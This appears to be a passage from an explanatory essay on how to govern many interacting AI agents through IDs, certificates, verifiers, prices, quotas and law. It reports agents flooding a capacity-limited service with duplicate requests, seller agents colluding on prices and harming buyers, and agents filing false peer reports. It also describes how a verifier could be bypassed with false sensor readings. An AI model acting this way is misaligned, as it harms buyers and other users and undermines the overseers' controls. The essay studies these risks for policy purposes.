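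Making an owner answerable also requires what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. Anyone can note a car's licence plate, but only some bodies can look up the driver. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them when a victim needs to take legal action.

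Finally, an ID could carry certificates that state, for example, which tools an agent can use or how much it may do without human approval. A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. There is evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified.

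These tools mainly help with monitoring agents and identifying their owners. They don't determine who should pay for harm, though activity logs can provide evidence. For example, if a user explicitly approved an action that harmed someone else, a record of the approval makes it easier to decide who was responsible.

### Where a host can make a breach impossible

A building's control system is a host with an unusual advantage, because it sits between the agents and the machinery. Ghoroghi imagines a summer afternoon in an office building when the electricity grid's agent asks for a 120-kilowatt cut in demand between 14:00 and 16:00. The building operator's agent offers to cut 150 kilowatts, for a higher payment, by letting the rooms warm up. The tenants' agent has agreed to raise the usual limit of 26°C to 27°C for the occasion. But no agreement between these agents can allow more than 28°C,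 because that limit protects occupants who have no part in the bargaining.

A program called the verifier checks the plan against a model of the building. It predicts a peak of 27.5°C, which exceeds the tenants' limit. The model's margin of error is 1.2 degrees, so the temperature could reach 28.7°C and exceed the ceiling too. The verifier rejects the plan, so the command never reaches the cooling plant. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak is now 26.7°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the verifier accepts the plan 47 seconds after the grid's first request.

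The system enforces the building's carbon limit after the fact, by checking the meters and penalising agents that keep exceeding it. It can wait because the building emits little in a single afternoon, and it doesn't act earlier because the forecast is uncertain. Ghoroghi would block actions in advance when the harm is immediate, it falls on people who can't renegotiate, and a program can check for it in time.

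Such a verifier's wrongful refusals are much harder to detect than its wrongful approvals. A thermometer will show that a plan should not have been allowed, but nobody can measure how warm the rooms would have become under a plan that was refused, so an appeal has to rely on a more detailed simulation. Someone could also get around the verifier with a false sensor reading or a command sent directly to the equipment. Most online harms, such as misleading advertisements, lack even a physical test like the thermometer reading.

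### An open network

When no single party hosts all the agents, nobody can remove one from the whole network. Each participant can still refuse to deal with an agent that has no ID or certificate, much as web browsers warn users about sites without a secure connection. This is a form of exclusion by peers, which worked better than costly punishment in the simulated markets. But it depends on wide adoption, because an ID is useful only if others recognise it.

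*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes shared software to fill the gap. According to a summary by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, its safeguards include permanent cryptographic identities, activity records that nobody can alter, and smart contracts, which are programs that encode the limits on a task and check whether an agent has kept to them. The software does part of a host's work, but it can act only on breaches it can detect.

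Markets are another way to steer agents where central control is impractical. *Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade with each other. The paper's main concern is how easily trouble in these markets could spread to the human economy. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar crash among agents might do less damage to the human economy if agents had their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

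However, somebody has to maintain those controls. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor decides how separate the two economies are, because that depends on what everyone does. A firm that lets its agents trade freely gains extra business while everyone shares the risk of a crash, so participants have a reason to undermine the barrier between the economies. The paper treats markets as compatible with central oversight.

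The same paper proposes auctions for scarce resources such as computing power, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Every user's agent receives the same amount of a special currency and bids for what its user needs. The result counts as fair if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency. More capable agents might still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would need another way to have their interests counted.

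### Sharing a limited service

To compare these approaches, suppose 100 firms each have an agent that uses the same online data service, which can answer 900 requests a minute. Sixty light users each need 5 answers a minute, and each answer is worth 5 cents to them. Forty heavy users each need 20 answers a minute, of which the first 15 are worth 3 cents each and the last 5 are worth 1 cent each. Together the agents need 1,100 answers a minute, 200 more than the service can provide.

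If the service chooses requests at random, each has an 82% chance of an answer. An agent that sends every request twice raises its chance to about 97%. But if all the agents do this, the chance falls to about 65%, because the service wastes capacity answering the same request twice. Anthropic saw agents behave this way when managing jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted.

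The table compares possible rules for the data service. It counts each request once, even if the service answers it twice.

| Rule | Requests answered per minute | Value of the answers | What an extra account gives a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and agents send each request once | 900 | $28.60 | Nothing |
| None, and agents send each request twice | 716 | $22.80 | Nothing |
| Quota of 9 requests per account | 660 | $25.80 | Up to 9 more requests |
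| Price of 2 cents per request | 900 | $33.00 | Nothing |
| Voted cap of 5 requests per account | 500 | $21.00 | Up to 5 more requests, and a vote |

The quota is easy to enforce because the service can reject an account's tenth request. But an equal quota wastes capacity that light users don't need. A quota of 15 would work as well as the price, though the host would first have to learn how much the agents use. Either quota gives heavy users a reason to open extra accounts.

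Any price between 1 and 3 cents makes heavy users drop their least valuable requests, and the host doesn't need to know which those are. Extra accounts don't help, since a firm with ten accounts pays as much per request as a firm with one. But at a price of 2 cents, the firms pay the host $18 a minute, which leaves them with $15 of the $33, less than they would keep under the free quota of 9. The host could return the money in equal shares, but then every fake account would get a share. Dworkin's auction has the same weakness, because each fake user would receive another budget.

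A vote could set the cap too low because most users are light users. Any cap from 5 to 15 meets all their needs, so they lose nothing by choosing 5, which leaves almost half of the service idle. The heavy users could gain a majority by opening 21 extra accounts.

Peer reporting adds little, because firms can't see each other's traffic and the host already counts it exactly. Reports might help reveal that several accounts belong to one firm. But agents would also gain from false reports when the service is overloaded, because removing any agent improves everyone else's chances. Agents also gained from false reports on Ye and Steinhardt's simulated social media site.

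A host that can verify its customers would probably do best with a quota that it adjusts to actual use. If it can't verify them, a price is safer.

### Objections to a central enforcer

Critics of a central enforcer worry first about its power. A platform that runs its own agents could favour them, and firms that depend on the platform may not be able to leave. Ghoroghi proposes a verifier independent of all the agents, with separate human auditors to hear appeals against its decisions and a permanent log of those decisions that everyone bound by the rules can inspect. This makes abuse easier to detect, but the outside checkers may also fail to do their job, as the TRUSTe case showed.

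A central enforcer is also a single point of failure, because a breakdown or hack would affect every agent that depends on it at once. In Ghoroghi's building, a refused command leaves the equipment on a schedule that the verifier has already approved. A similar default could apply when the verifier itself fails, but a market has no equally obvious default. Anderson adds that monitors should ideally come from a different model family than the agents they watch, so that both are less likely to go wrong at the same time.

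Enforcing rules across borders is difficult mainly for states, since a national regulator may struggle to fine an owner abroad. A platform can exclude an agent or keep its owner's deposit wherever the owner lives. But as Ghoroghi notes, such sanctions matter only to the extent that the agent values what the institution controls.

Privacy may be the hardest of these objections to answer. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that privacy law limits central logging, and that agents from different organisations may have no authority they all trust. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked logs could show attackers which agents are worth targeting. Each firm could instead keep its own logs while an intermediary holds the owners' names, or an ID could prove only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Either approach protects privacy but makes harm that is split across many agents even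 harder to find, because nobody sees all the pieces.

### Objections to doing without one

Without a body that verifies identities, an excluded agent can return under a new name. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream computer-generated songs. Supporters of open networks can reply that prices and deposits work whatever name an agent uses. That is a good answer for a rate-limited service, but a deposit large enough to deter serious fraud would also keep out many small owners.

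A second objection is that nobody may be answerable when agents that each followed the rules cause harm together. For a building, Ghoroghi suggests that the money could come from the owner, the company that maintains the verifier, the agents' vendors, or a pool funded by a levy on agents in proportion to their use. A pool can compensate victims without proof of which agent was at fault. But somebody still has to collect the levy, and each owner has less reason to be careful because everyone shares the cost of carelessness.

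Collusion is the most serious objection, because self-governance can make it worse. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. This cooperation among sellers harmed buyers, who had no say in it.

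Economists normally expect a new seller to undercut such a cartel. But Anthropic also found that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices, so a new seller's agent might match the others' prices. The Cournot experiment suggests that an outside enforcer can do more, although an enforcer in a real market would have less exact data.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Existing laws cover parts of the problem. Banks have to verify their customers, so an agent's payment can often be traced to a person or company. Because agents are not legal persons, a victim has to make a claim against whoever is behind the agent. Identity binding would help by providing evidence that an agent signed a contract on its owner's behalf.

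The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems and their providers individually. In the December 2026 version of the agenda, Ghoroghi finds that neither the Act nor other current instruments expressly provide assurance for groups of agents that each comply with the rules but interact with one another. The Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could be part of that notice, but knowing that an agent is an AI doesn't identify its owner.

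The Act may regulate some of the enforcers themselves. Ghoroghi notes that a verifier that controls heating or electricity use could count as a high-risk system if it meets the Act's definition of AI and protects critical infrastructure. It would then need a formal assessment. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

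Ghoroghi compares the gap to one in financial regulation, which used to focus on whether each firm was solvent and later expanded to cover the stability of the whole system. A similar change for AI would make somebody responsible for what a population of agents does together, even when every agent has passed its own tests.
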